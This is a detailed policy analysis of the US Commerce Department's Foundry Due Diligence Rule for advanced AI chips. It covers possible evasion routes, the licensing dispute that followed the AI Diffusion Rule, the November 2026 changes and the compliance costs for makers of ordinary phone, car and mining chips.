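In November 2026, BIS stopped accepting transistor counts for unlisted designers in certain places. 이 lists these as Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and reports that the change also applies to designers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. According to the article, the aim was to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from dividing AI chips into pieces below the limit and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them. Neither the article nor BIS's summary of the rule names a company that had done this, so the method is undocumented.

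Under the change, unlisted designers outside the five listed countries can still use the transistor count. A front company could move to a country that is not on the list, although the Commerce Secretary can add countries to it.

### False figures

A false datasheet can do more damage than a false transistor count. The transistor test limits the size of the chip, but an approved or authorized designer can clear a chip of any size by understating its speed. Several parties might discover the lie, though most would discover it late.

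| Who could detect it | When | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry | Before the wafers ship | A layout full of multipliers on a supposedly slow chip |
| The packager | After the wafers arrive | HBM, or more logic dies than the customer described |
| BIS | Months later, or during an inspection | Orders too large for the company, or records that contradict its figures |
| Outside engineers | Once the chip is in use | A teardown or a speed test |

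The foundry has the best opportunity to detect evasion but little reason to look for it, since a trusted designer's datasheet is enough to overcome the presumption. In its explanation of the January 2025 rule, BIS wrote that foundries must still carry out "continuous technical and KYC [know your customer] due diligence" on approved and authorized designers and report the results. BIS did not explain what the technical checks should involve, and the vetting form does not cover the chip's design.

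In the Huawei case, engineers at an outside firm, TechInsights, found the die when they took the processor apart. By then, Huawei may already have had more than 2 million such dies.

The maximum penalties for lying are severe. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a willful violation can lead to a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, and BIS can impose them without proving intent. US export regulations also prohibit false statements that reach BIS through another company, so a designer cannot escape liability by lying only to its foundry.

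These penalties matter most to companies with something to lose. A front company may have few assets and no staff in a country that would extradite them, and its owners can abandon it once the chips arrive. BIS can put it on the Entity List, but by then the owners may have set up another. The foundry cannot disappear this way, so much of the rule's force comes from its fear of being held responsible for a customer's lie. BIS would probably be more lenient with a foundry that had relied in good faith on a trusted designer's datasheet, but Note 1 does not guarantee immunity.

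No public case appears to show an approved or authorized company giving false figures under the rule. Even the Huawei case is not clear evidence of a false datasheet, because it is not known what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip.

### Hidden owners and hidden customers

An overseas subsidiary that discloses its Chinese parent gains nothing from being located outside China. The risk of evasion comes from companies that hide a Chinese parent, or that have no Chinese parent but work for a Chinese customer.

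On the vetting form for authorized designers, the foundry answers questions about Chinese parents and owners. It also states whether public corporate records contradict what the designer says about itself, and whether companies in third countries with no other part in the deal are making payments. The foundry has to answer from public records and what the designer tells it.

Even a careful check of headquarters and ownership can fail:

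- Someone in an eligible country may hold the shares on behalf of a Chinese company.
- Several Chinese investors may together own most of the company without any one of them being its parent.
- A Chinese company may move its headquarters abroad while its managers and main customers stay in China.
- An independent designer may have no Chinese owners but design the chip for a Chinese client.

The third possibility is hard to distinguish from ordinary business. Shu (2026), in *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label*, reported that a growing number of Chinese technology and chip companies were setting up corporate entities in Singapore and manufacturing in Malaysia to reduce their association with China. Companies may have good commercial reasons for doing this, and it is not evidence of evasion, but it means that a front company in Singapore would look much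 like many legitimate businesses there.

In the fourth case, an ownership check finds nothing because the designer has no suspicious ownership ties. CSIS named "intermediary design firms" and shell companies as ways for Chinese firms to get around the controls. The vetting form covers whether the designer has refused to answer questions about its end users, but a dishonest designer can give a false answer.

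Until November 2026, an unlisted designer in Singapore could avoid the form that BIS requires for authorized designers by having an approved packager attest to its chip's transistor count. The foundry then had only its general duty to investigate red flags. BIS has since closed that route in Singapore, so such a designer now needs an approval or a license, either of which will involve US officials.

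BIS also went beyond headquarters in another part of the November rule, a new control on data centers that serve Chinese companies. BIS says that to comply, foundries, chip exporters and data centers must look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. That should help with the first two cases in the list above, though a foundry still has to find the owners. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore's government responded that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

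These changes may push front companies toward US allies. A hidden Chinese owner would gain far more from authorized status in Taiwan or Japan than from the transistor count in Singapore, because authorized status doesn't limit the chip's size. A front company there would still have to get past the vetting form and perhaps closer attention from the local government.

There is fairly strong evidence that Chinese companies use intermediaries in general, but little evidence that they use them to place foundry orders. In January 2025, BIS wrote of persistent evasion through shell companies but named no companies. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said in June 2026 that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, "very likely at scale", according to Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters. Those chips were finished Nvidia products, so the purchases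 do not show that a front company had ordered its own design from a foundry.

McGuire also warned that this could happen, as did Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim. In a letter to BIS reported by Reuters, the two senators wrote that failing to address such orders would "substantially undermine every other restriction" on China's access to advanced computing. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter quoted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited reporting that the gap "may be allowing an unknown number of high-end semiconductors to reach Beijing". None of these statements identifies a diverted shipment.

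### Many weaker chips

The transistor test applies to each package separately. BIS sets no limit on how many packages a customer can order, even if the customer plans to connect them in one data center.

The 250-square-millimeter die from the first section has a TPP of 1,500 and falls below every threshold in 3A090. It would take 24 of these chips to match the TPP of one Nvidia B200, and 240,000 to match 10,000 B200s. A standard wafer holds about 240 dies of that size, so the order would need around 1,000 wafers, plus extra for defects. That is a large order for an unknown start-up, and the vetting form and quarterly reports could draw attention to it, but it would be unremarkable for an established company that sells millions of chips.

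Making the chips work together is harder. A model spread over 24 times as many processors needs far more networking, and the processors spend more of their time waiting for data from one another. At the efficiency of Nvidia's A100, an older 7-nanometer chip, they would also need nearly three times as much power as the B200s for the same TPP, not counting the network.

Google trained PaLM on TPU v4 chips with a combined TPP of about 26 million, equal to roughly 730 B200s. Those chips are fast enough to fall under 3A090.a, so the example shows only that a chip with a small transistor count can be useful in a large system.

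BIS now limits the combined performance of chips in another rule. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 Nvidia H100s) to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains. Data centers that work as a single system count together. But the requirement applies only to chips and computers that are already on the control list for their performance, so it would not cover the 1,500-TPP chip, even in an order of 240,000. A separate US control on supercomputers in China can apply to weaker chips, but it is based on 32-bit and 64-bit speed, and a designer can leave most of that capability out of an AI chip.

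A designer based in China can no longer exploit this weakness openly. Since November 2026 it has had no way to overcome the presumption, so a foundry needs a license to supply it with even a slow chip made on an advanced process. A designer elsewhere can still sell chips below the thresholds to ordinary Chinese customers. This is generally legal because BIS chose in 3A090 not to restrict chips that weak, and a foundry's transistor count does not change that.

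### Production at Chinese foundries

The presumption works only if the foundry is willing to obey it. TSMC and Samsung have reason to comply because they depend on US customers and equipment, but SMIC, which makes processor dies for Huawei, is already on the Entity List and has less to lose. US law may well apply to those dies because SMIC uses American tools, and BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend processors had probably been made in violation of US export controls. These controls are hard to enforce inside China, so the US government relies mainly on restricting the equipment and HBM that Chinese manufacturers can buy.

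Estimates of Chinese production differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend processors that year. SemiAnalysis's estimate was about four times as high, though it counted shipments, which could include processors built from Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies.

Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Huawei's 910C has two dies and a TPP of about 12,800, so 1.6 million of its dies would have roughly the same combined TPP as 280,000 B200s. The 1.6 million figure is a company target, and some of the dies will be defective or lack the HBM they need. McGuire estimated in a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He favors strict export controls, but he based his estimate on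 Huawei's reported production plans, which would tend to overstate China's output.

### Which weakness matters most

On current evidence, the hidden customer is the most serious evasion risk. The TSMC dies show how much a single successful order can supply. Kessler's figure of 200,000 processors implies at most 400,000 dies in 2025, if each processor used two. Huawei is thought to have received at least 2 million dies from TSMC, at least five times as many.

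Hiding the customer can also defeat the rule's other safeguards. A front company that becomes an authorized designer does not need to keep its chips' transistor counts low or find a dishonest packager. It still has to lie about the chip's speed, but BIS has told foundries to accept the figures that authorized designers give them.

Checking ownership more thoroughly would prevent only some evasion. Sophgo was openly Chinese, so if it deceived TSMC, the deception was presumably about the chip or its eventual user. A future intermediary could be an independent designer in an allied country, working for a Chinese client. To detect this, a foundry or BIS would have to ask who was buying the finished chips and then check the answer with the buyer.

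The lack of public cases since January 2025 is only slightly reassuring. Outsiders found the Huawei die because it was in a processor they could get hold of and take apart. They might never see a chip that a Chinese company used only in its own data centers.

Chinese production could change this ranking. If Huawei makes 1.6 million dies a year, another diversion as large as the one from TSMC would equal one to two years of its own output. That would still be a serious failure, but Huawei would depend less on the diverted dies.

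## Where a license is required and whether the rule was enforced

The safeguards against evasion work only if a foundry that cannot overcome the presumption must ask for a license. Note 1 to 3A090.a makes foundries and packagers treat certain chips as 3A090.a chips, but it does not itself require a license. A chip that a foundry only presumes to be a 3A090.a chip therefore needs a license only for countries where an actual 3A090.a chip would need one.

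This hardly mattered in January 2025, when a 3A090.a chip needed a license for every country. But that worldwide requirement came from a separate rule, which BIS announced in May 2025 it would not enforce. Foundries' remaining obligations were unclear until November 2026, when BIS replaced the worldwide requirement with one that covered only certain countries.

### A requirement borrowed from the AI Diffusion Rule

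The separate rule was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published one day before the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to AI chips, and it added controls on the weights of some AI models. To implement the tiers, BIS required a license for 3A090.a chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted buyers.

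The Foundry Due Diligence Rule relied on the worldwide license requirement. For example, a Malaysian company that is neither approved nor authorized might order a chip with 45 billion transistors from TSMC. The chip fails the transistor test, so TSMC must presume that it is an AI processor. If the worldwide requirement applies, TSMC needs a license to send the chip to Malaysia, and US officials can examine the order. If only the older requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 applies, TSMC can ship the presumed AI processor without a license, because Malaysia is in none of those groups.

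Bare dies were the main worry, because a foundry that ships wafers cannot itself vouch for the finished package. The worldwide requirement made such a foundry either find an approved packager to do so or apply for a license.

The AI Diffusion Rule had also extended the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to every destination. If that extension had lapsed too, a foundry in Taiwan could have argued that US law no longer applied to a die going to Malaysia. Morrison Foerster noted that it had been unclear since May 2025 which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were still valid.

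### What the May 2025 announcement changed

BIS made its announcement two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's obligations were due to start. Chip companies and US allies had protested the rule, and the new administration promised to replace it.

The announcement did not amend the regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes it as guidance, which BIS formalized only in November 2026. More than a year after the announcement, eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained the AI Diffusion Rule's license requirement for model weights and a paragraph headed "Worldwide license requirement" that covered 3A090.a chips.

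The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meanwhile continued to maintain the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. In April 2026, when it gave designers more time to apply for approval, it described the presumption as current law and referred readers to the paragraph containing the worldwide license requirement. BIS would have had little reason to extend a deadline in a rule it considered no longer in force.

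### The guidance and letters of 2026

The dispute began with finished chips. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that sellers needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) gave Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350X as examples.

Critics took the guidance as an admission that Chinese companies had been able to buy such chips through foreign subsidiaries. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. Tech Times also said the gap may have lasted 18 months, but only about a year passed between BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and the new guidance.

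The guidance only partly clarified which foundry orders needed a license. A Singapore subsidiary that disclosed its Chinese parent clearly needed a license for its dies. The guidance did not cover a Singapore company with no known Chinese parent, even if it was secretly working for a Chinese customer. Whether a foundry needed a license to supply that company depended on the worldwide requirement.

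Members of Congress from both parties pressed BIS on foundries over the summer:

- In June, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, urged BIS to deal with orders that front companies might place at foundries. A press report the same month said that the Commerce Department had dropped plans for tighter guidance.
- In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, cited reporting that high-end chips might be reaching China through the gap.
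- On August 6, Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to confirm that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule remained in effect.

Moolenaar's letter is the most useful of these because it sets out the legal problem. He wrote that the worldwide requirement "first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule", so foundries could take BIS's announcement to cover their own obligations too. As far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect, and many companies in the industry seemed to accept that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries. He worried that a foundry might adopt the looser reading later, or use it as a defense if BIS brought a case.

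As a remedy, he suggested that BIS either issue guidance like that of May 31, confirming that foundries still needed licenses worldwide, or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide requirement just for foundries and packagers.

Moolenaar compared the danger to Sophgo's orders from TSMC, but the comparison is imperfect. Sophgo was openly Chinese, and a 3A090.a chip bound for China needed a license under any reading of the rule. The doubt about the worldwide license requirement concerned companies in other countries. A buyer repeating Sophgo's order could have exploited that doubt only by first setting up a company in a place such as Malaysia and hiding its connection to China.

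### What the legal texts support

The regulation supported the officials who denied that there was a gap for overseas subsidiaries. The paragraph on 3A090.a chips in the eCFR covered "any destination worldwide", which includes a Chinese company's office in Malaysia. But neither that paragraph nor the one on weaker chips mentions where the buyer's parent is based, so within that section of the regulations, BIS could demand a license for the Malaysian office only under the worldwide requirement. BIS was therefore enforcing that requirement for Chinese subsidiaries, even though it had said it would not enforce the rule that created it.

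The critics still had a good point about how sellers would have understood the law. A distributor that had read the May 2025 announcement could reasonably have concluded that it no longer needed a license to sell to Malaysia, and nothing in the surviving text indicated that sales to Chinese subsidiaries there were different.

Foundries had less excuse for that conclusion, because BIS had dealt with them separately. In its February 2025 correction, BIS said their worldwide requirement began on January 31, 2025, the compliance date in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. For the next three and a half months, the requirement applied to foundries but not yet to anyone else, which is hard to explain if their obligation was merely part of the AI Diffusion Rule.

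The best evidence for the other side is BIS's own explanation of the November 2026 rule. BIS listed the worldwide requirement among the changes "implemented by the AI Diffusion rule" and wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". It made no exception for foundries in either passage. A foundry accused of shipping dies without a license in 2025 would surely quote both in its defense.

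The legal arguments fairly strongly favor the reading that foundries needed licenses worldwide until November 19, 2026. The requirement was in the regulations, and BIS had twice connected it to Note 1. But the uncertainty still weakened the rule, because BIS would have had trouble punishing a foundry that ignored the requirement after May 2025. The foundry could say that BIS had publicly told companies it would not enforce the rule the requirement came from.

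Little is publicly known about how the Foundry Due Diligence Rule has worked in practice. BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty against any foundry or packager under the rule. In the correction, BIS estimated that the rule would add 375 license applications a year, but there seems to be no published count of how many arrived. Moolenaar asked for a briefing by August 31 on whether BIS had found any diversion caused by companies not following the rule, and no answer is public.

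TSMC had good reason to comply whatever the law required. It was already under investigation over Sophgo and would have gained little by relying on a doubtful legal theory to supply another unknown customer. There is less evidence about other foundries.

### What BIS changed in November 2026

BIS released the November 2026 rule on November 15, and it took effect four days later. In the press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually disclaim authorship of their own rules. The disclaimer fits the report that the Commerce Department had dropped tighter guidance in June, but it doesn't show that BIS opposed the new rule.

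Most of the rule concerns data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. (The text refers to "super intelligence" or SI chips, because an executive order replaced the term AI.) Three changes matter for foundries:

- BIS rescinded the worldwide license requirement, along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- It restored the requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considered the risk of diversion there unacceptable.
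- It reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where AI chips need a license.

BIS described the last change only in general terms in its summary. 이 gave the most specific account, reporting that BIS stopped these designers from using paragraphs b and c of Note 1 and left them only their own attestation under paragraph a.

The table shows the effect on a chip that is in fact too slow to fall under 3A090.a. Its designer is unlisted, unauthorized and locally owned, and the foundry packages the chip in Taiwan and ships it to the designer's home country. The last column relies on 이's account.

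| Designer's country | Transistors in the package | License needed under the January 2025 rule as written | License needed if BIS did not enforce the worldwide requirement | License needed since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 20 billion | No | No | Yes |
| China | 45 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia | 20 billion | No | No | Yes |
| Malaysia | 45 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
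| Philippines | 20 billion | No | No | No |
| Philippines | 45 billion | Yes | No | No |

BIS sided with the critics on Malaysia and went further, so even small chips now need a license. It decided against them on the Philippines, which is on none of the lists. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, as Moolenaar had suggested, but neither BIS nor Morrison Foerster lists a separate worldwide requirement for foundries among the changes. The freedom to ship now seems to be the law for much of the world, though Moolenaar had called it "highly damaging" when it was only an interpretation.

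A front company could therefore move from Malaysia to the Philippines, and the Commerce Secretary would probably add the Philippines to the list only after someone noticed the problem.

### Designers headquartered in China

A designer headquartered in China now has no way to overcome the presumption. BIS has never let Chinese companies become approved or authorized designers, but until November 2026 they could rely on a transistor count. For example, TSMC makes Xiaomi's XRING O1 phone processor on a 3-nanometer process. The chip has 19 billion transistors, so a foundry or approved packager could have attested that it was below the limit.

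License exception ACM is closed to recipients headquartered in China, and the presumption rules out exceptions NAC and ACA. A foundry can therefore lawfully supply a Chinese designer with a covered advanced logic chip, even one for a smartwatch, only with an individual license.

The same is true of a designer in a third country whose ultimate parent is Chinese. It can't avoid the requirement by having the chips delivered outside China, because BIS also requires a license for 3A090.a chips that go to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

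An independent Malaysian or Singaporean designer is somewhat better off, because it can apply for approval. If a recipient in one of the five added countries has an American parent, BIS waives the license requirement as long as the shipper files reports. An unlisted American start-up might therefore be able to receive chips at its Singapore office even though the presumption still applies.

Whether a license is required is less clear when a Malaysian designer's chips never enter Malaysia. BIS closed the transistor-count routes based on the designer's location, but it describes the new license requirement as "destination-based". If TSMC ships the designer's chips directly from Taiwan to a customer in Germany, they are still presumed to be 3A090.a chips, but such chips would not normally need a license for Germany. BIS said it wanted oversight of companies from these countries that use foundries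 elsewhere, so it probably did not intend for these shipments to go without a license, but its summary of the rule does not resolve the question.

Israel raises a similar problem because it is in both Group D:4 and Group A:6. On 이's account, the D:4 listing means an unlisted Israeli designer can no longer use a transistor count. But for the weaker 3A090.b chips, the regulations exempt A:6 countries from the license requirement. If the restored requirement for 3A090.a has the same exemption, the presumption would still apply to an Israeli designer's chip but would not make a license necessary to ship it to Israel.

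### What the presumption still does where no license is needed

A foundry can ship the Philippine designer's 45-billion-transistor chip to the Philippines without a license, but it must still apply the presumption to the chip.

The chip may pass through a country where a license is required. Malaysia is a major center for chip packaging, and the new requirement covers shipments to or within it. If the foundry sends the wafers to a Malaysian packager, it needs a license for that step unless it can overcome the presumption. The Philippine designer can still use a transistor count, so a 20-billion-transistor chip would overcome the presumption if the packager is approved. The larger chip would not, and the foundry could not use ACM for it because the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

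The exclusion for American companies may not cover a US packager's plant in Malaysia, because a packager is usually neither the final recipient nor the user of the chips. BIS describes the exclusion as applying to chips "destined to" US-owned companies, but according to Morrison Foerster, the US company must be one or the other.

The presumption also affects what the foundry must find out about its customer. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, so a presumed AI chip remains subject to US law wherever it goes. If the Philippine designer has a Chinese parent company, the foundry needs a license.

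The new control on data centers that serve Chinese companies applies worldwide too. A foundry often doesn't know which data center a die will go to, so for most orders its checks will probably consist mostly of asking the designer.

An honest designer in the Philippines or an allied country only has to answer some questions, though it also has a reason to avoid Malaysian packagers. The presumption is now a much smaller obstacle to a dishonest designer than it was on paper in January 2025. Such a designer doesn't have to provide a datasheet or a transistor count to get a chip delivered, so a false answer about its owners and customers may be enough.

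### How BIS reviews license applications

If a foundry needs a license, its chances of getting one depend on BIS's review policy. For China, BIS had long applied a presumption of denial to AI chips, meaning it refused an application unless there was a strong reason to approve it.

In January 2026, BIS (2026) relaxed this for some commercially available chips. It now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the exporter meets certain conditions. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 based on AMD's advertised speed, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above it.

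Almost any phone processor is far below both limits, but the policy's conditions do not fit a foundry shipping a Chinese designer's chip. The policy covers exports from the United States, where an independent company must test the chips before they leave, but TSMC ships from Taiwan. The Federal Register text also limits sales to China and Macau to half the quantity of the same product that customers buy for use in the United States, so the limit for a chip sold only in China would be zero.

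The presumption of denial therefore seems to apply to these chips. Taken literally, this means BIS would presume denial for a phone chip with a TPP of a few hundred, yet consider an H200, with a TPP of nearly 16,000, on its merits. Officials can see a chip's actual performance in the application, and they may well approve harmless chips. But BIS does not appear to have published a separate policy for chips that are controlled only because of the foundry rule's presumption, so a Chinese designer cannot predict the outcome.

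In its summary of the November rule, BIS also gave no review policy for ordinary shipments to the five added countries, although it promised case-by-case review under the data-center control. Foundries had little time to resolve these questions. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule has a 30-day grace period for qualifying shipments already in transit. Making a wafer on an advanced process takes about three months, so many orders that were lawful when placed probably needed a license by the time they were finished.

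The rule is in force, and BIS is accepting comments on it until January 19, 2027. In its response, BIS could state whether a Malaysian designer's chips need a license if they never enter Malaysia, and could set a separate review policy for chips far below the 3A090 thresholds.

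## What the rule costs customers whose chips are not for AI

Phones alone contain far more covered advanced logic chips than data centers do. In the January 2025 rule, BIS acknowledged that the presumption could capture a "substantial number of low-risk transactions" and said that the three ways to overcome it were meant to let those transactions through.

For the makers of ordinary chips, the cost depends less on the chip than on who designed it and where that company is based.

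### Phones, cars, base stations and mining machines

Xiaomi's XRING O1 phone processor shows the January 2025 rule working roughly as BIS intended. The chip has 19 billion transistors on about 109 square millimeters. Multiplying its area by transistor density, a cruder method, still gives only about 23 billion, assuming TSMC's 3-nanometer process fits 215 million transistors into a square millimeter. The chip could ship without a license if TSMC or an approved packager supplied the transistor count.

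NIO, a Chinese maker of electric cars, says its 5-nanometer driving chip, the NX9031, has more than 50 billion transistors. No packager could bring that count under the limit, so from January 31, 2025, the foundry needed a license to send the chip to China.

The available figures don't show whether this is a false alarm, even though the chip steers cars. NIO says one NX9031 does the work of four of the industry's flagship chips. NIO's earlier cars carried four Nvidia Orin chips, each rated at 254 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. If NIO was comparing against four Orins at that rating, the NX9031 has a TPP of about 8,100, and 3A090.a covers it whatever its market. If the Orin rating counts the speed gained by skipping zeros, as Nvidia's ratings often do, the TPP is nearer 4,100 and the chip is exempt because it isn't for data centers. A foundry could not tell from the outside which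 is true, and BIS wrote the rule for that situation.

NIO began delivering cars with the chip in March 2025 and put it in more models that spring. The company does not appear to have said whether its foundry obtained a license or whether it had stockpiled chips before the deadline.

Designers in allied countries have had a much easier time, but the rule does not treat them all equally. Nokia is an approved designer and its Swedish rival Ericsson is not, although both design chips for mobile base stations. Ericsson can qualify as an authorized designer, so its datasheets count too, but the foundry must first fill in a vetting form with basic questions such as whether the company has a website. The form is a nuisance, but it should not stop any chips from being shipped.

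Bitcoin-mining chips are the clearest case of a covered chip with no AI use. They compute only SHA-256, by adding, shifting and comparing bits. Their TPP should be close to zero because they do none of the multiplication it measures. They are also small. A 30-square-millimeter die, made on a process that fits 170 million transistors per square millimeter, has at most about 5 billion transistors. Yet the American company Block can clear such a chip with a datasheet, while Canaan, a mining-machine maker headquartered in Singapore, has had to rely on a transistor count and can no longer use one.

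| Chip | Designer's headquarters | What could clear it from January 2025 | What has been needed since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi XRING O1, 19 billion transistors | China | A transistor count from the foundry or an approved packager | A license |
| NIO NX9031, over 50 billion | China | Nothing, so a license | A license |
| Ericsson base-station chip | Sweden | A datasheet, with reporting to BIS | The same, plus an application for approval after December 31 |
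| Block mining chip | United States | A datasheet | A datasheet |
| Canaan mining chip | Singapore | A transistor count | Approval of the designer, or a license |

The last column assumes that the foundry ships the chip to the designer's home country and that BIS has not added any of these companies to its list of approved designers. There is no sign that BIS has added any.

### The scramble for approved packagers

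BIS published the rule on January 16, 2025, and required compliance 15 days later, on January 31, in the middle of the Lunar New Year holiday. Shipments already on their way that day could go ahead if they arrived by March 3. There was no similar allowance for wafers still in production, so many of the chips affected in February had been ordered before customers could have known about the rule.

Chinese trade media reported in early February that TSMC had told Chinese design companies that from January 31 it would hold chips made at 16 nanometers and below unless an approved packager was handling them and had sent TSMC a signed attestation. Note 1 sets similar conditions for wafers that TSMC does not package itself. The reports said some designers had to move their packaging as a result. There seems to be no public figure for how many orders TSMC held, how long it held them or what the moves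 cost.

Designers that used Chinese packagers had to change the most. Suppose a Shanghai company ordered a small camera chip from TSMC's plant in Nanjing, which has a 16-nanometer line. Until 2025, it could send the wafers to JCET or Tongfu, which are both based in the same province as the plant. Neither can become an approved packager, so the company had to find another one, no matter how few transistors its chip had. It might have been able to use Amkor's Shanghai plant, if BIS's approval of Amkor covers that plant.

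Changing packagers is slow because the new packager has to design or copy the base that the die sits on, set up the customer's test program and show that the packages don't fail early. For car chips, one standard reliability test runs the chip hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and a designer normally repeats such tests after moving to a new assembly site. A phone company that misses a launch because of the delay loses much more than it pays the packager.

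A designer pays most of that cost only once, when it moves to an approved packager. Each later order needs an attestation, which costs much less. Approved packagers may also be able to charge more because there are so few of them, but no published price data show whether they have.

### What BIS thought it would cost

BIS expected the January 2025 rule to produce 375 more license applications a year. At the 29.4 minutes BIS allows for each, these would take about 184 hours. BIS also expected 1,704 more submissions of other kinds, including the reports on authorized designers and requests to join the approved lists, and estimated that these would take 385 hours. The total is under 570 hours a year worldwide, less than a third of one full-time job.

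The estimated number of license applications is at least plausible. TSMC alone made nearly 12,000 different products for more than 500 customers in 2024, across all its processes. If BIS expected only a few hundred applications from all foundries and packagers combined, it must have assumed that almost all covered chips would overcome the presumption.

The estimated hours are harder to believe. A total of 385 hours for 1,704 submissions allows under 14 minutes each, which is little time to answer 21 questions about a customer and explain any worrying answers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the deadline for authorized designers in April 2026, it estimated that 20 more approved designers would also add 385 hours. Two such different tasks are unlikely to take exactly the same time, so the agency may have reused the earlier number.

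These estimates cover only paperwork. They leave out the costs of requalifying a package, holding finished wafers or missing a product launch, which would account for most of the harm to an ordinary customer. BIS did not have to estimate those costs because the government did not class the rule as a "significant regulatory action". BIS did not have to analyze the effect on small businesses either, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first. Nobody in government appears to have published an estimate of what the rule costs a phone or camera company.

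The figures also date from before November 2026, when Chinese designers with small chips lost the option of avoiding a license, so 375 applications a year is probably too low.

### What the chip industry asked for

The fullest list of complaints came from the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) in March 2025. The association represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue and many foreign companies, so it speaks for both foundries and their customers. It accepted the need for controls and asked mainly for exemptions, though some of its requests are better than others.

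The association wanted BIS to drop the presumption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It argued that typical commercial chips are far below the level that worries BIS. With this exemption, the camera company in the example above would not have had to change packagers.

The security objection is that a small die can be one piece of a large processor. Ten dies with 9 billion transistors each make a 90-billion-transistor package, and under the exemption nobody would have to vouch for the package. The association partly anticipated this when it suggested that BIS, if worried about HBM, could limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent such as a die-to-die connection. That would help a lot, because dies that share the work of one processor need fast links, and a foundry may be able to find the circuits for those links in the layout. It would not address a single die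 fast enough to meet the 3A090.a thresholds with fewer than 10 billion transistors.

The association also wanted relief for wafers that carry prototypes from several customers. If BIS insisted on a limit, the association proposed 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per end user per production run.

The association's reason was that the foundry fixes each die's transistor count before shipping, which reduces the risk that someone will package the dies into a more powerful chip. This argument is weak, since a fixed count does not stop anyone from packaging two dies together. The small number of dies is a much better reason. If 600 dies each had just under 30 billion transistors and matched the H100's performance per transistor, they would equal about 220 H100s. That is enough for a useful research cluster, but trivial compared with the 2 million or more dies Huawei is thought to have received.

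The proposed limit has two weaknesses, however. Ten wafers filled with one design of that size would yield nearly 2,000 dies, over three times the other limit. Both limits also reset with each production run, so a customer could keep booking runs to get more dies. BIS could grant the request with a yearly cap on dies and lose very little security.

Foundries make test chips to check their own processes and sometimes send them out for packaging. The association asked BIS to exempt these chips because they come back to the foundry and have no commercial use.

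This is the easiest request to grant. It is odd for a foundry to presume that a chip it designed itself might be an AI processor. The rule may not even apply, because BIS describes a front-end fabricator as a company that makes chips designed by someone else. The remaining risks are that a packager might keep some of the chips, or that a foundry might pass off a customer's design as its own test chip. In its explanation, the association refers to sending the chips to an approved packager, but its proposed wording for the regulation would allow any packager. BIS could fix that by adding the word "approved".

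The association wanted BIS to leave dummy transistors out of the count. A die with 31 billion transistors, 5% of them dummies, would pass only if the dummies were left out.

A designer could abuse the exclusion by labeling working circuits as dummies or by switching on spare ones later. But foundries often add the dummies themselves or supply the software that does, so they can check this claim better than most of a designer's claims. The exclusion would not help a foundry that uses the area method, which multiplies area by density regardless of what the transistors do, so BIS's silence on the matter makes little difference.

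**Attestations for packages that do not exist yet.** The association's last request was that a foundry be allowed to send wafers to an approved packager without first getting the packager's attestation.

The packager would still check the finished chips before shipping them, but if it discovered a problem only after assembly, dozens or thousands of dies might already be in another country. Asking the packager to state in advance how many dies it plans to put in each package is a modest requirement, and BIS could make it less burdensome by calling the statement a promise. The packager would then attest to the count only when it had a package to examine.

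BIS has not publicly adopted any of these five requests. The April 2026 rule changed only one date. Neither BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule nor Morrison Foerster's lists an exemption for small chips, prototypes or test chips. For a designer in China or Malaysia, the rule became stricter, since even an accurate count of 1 billion transistors no longer helps.

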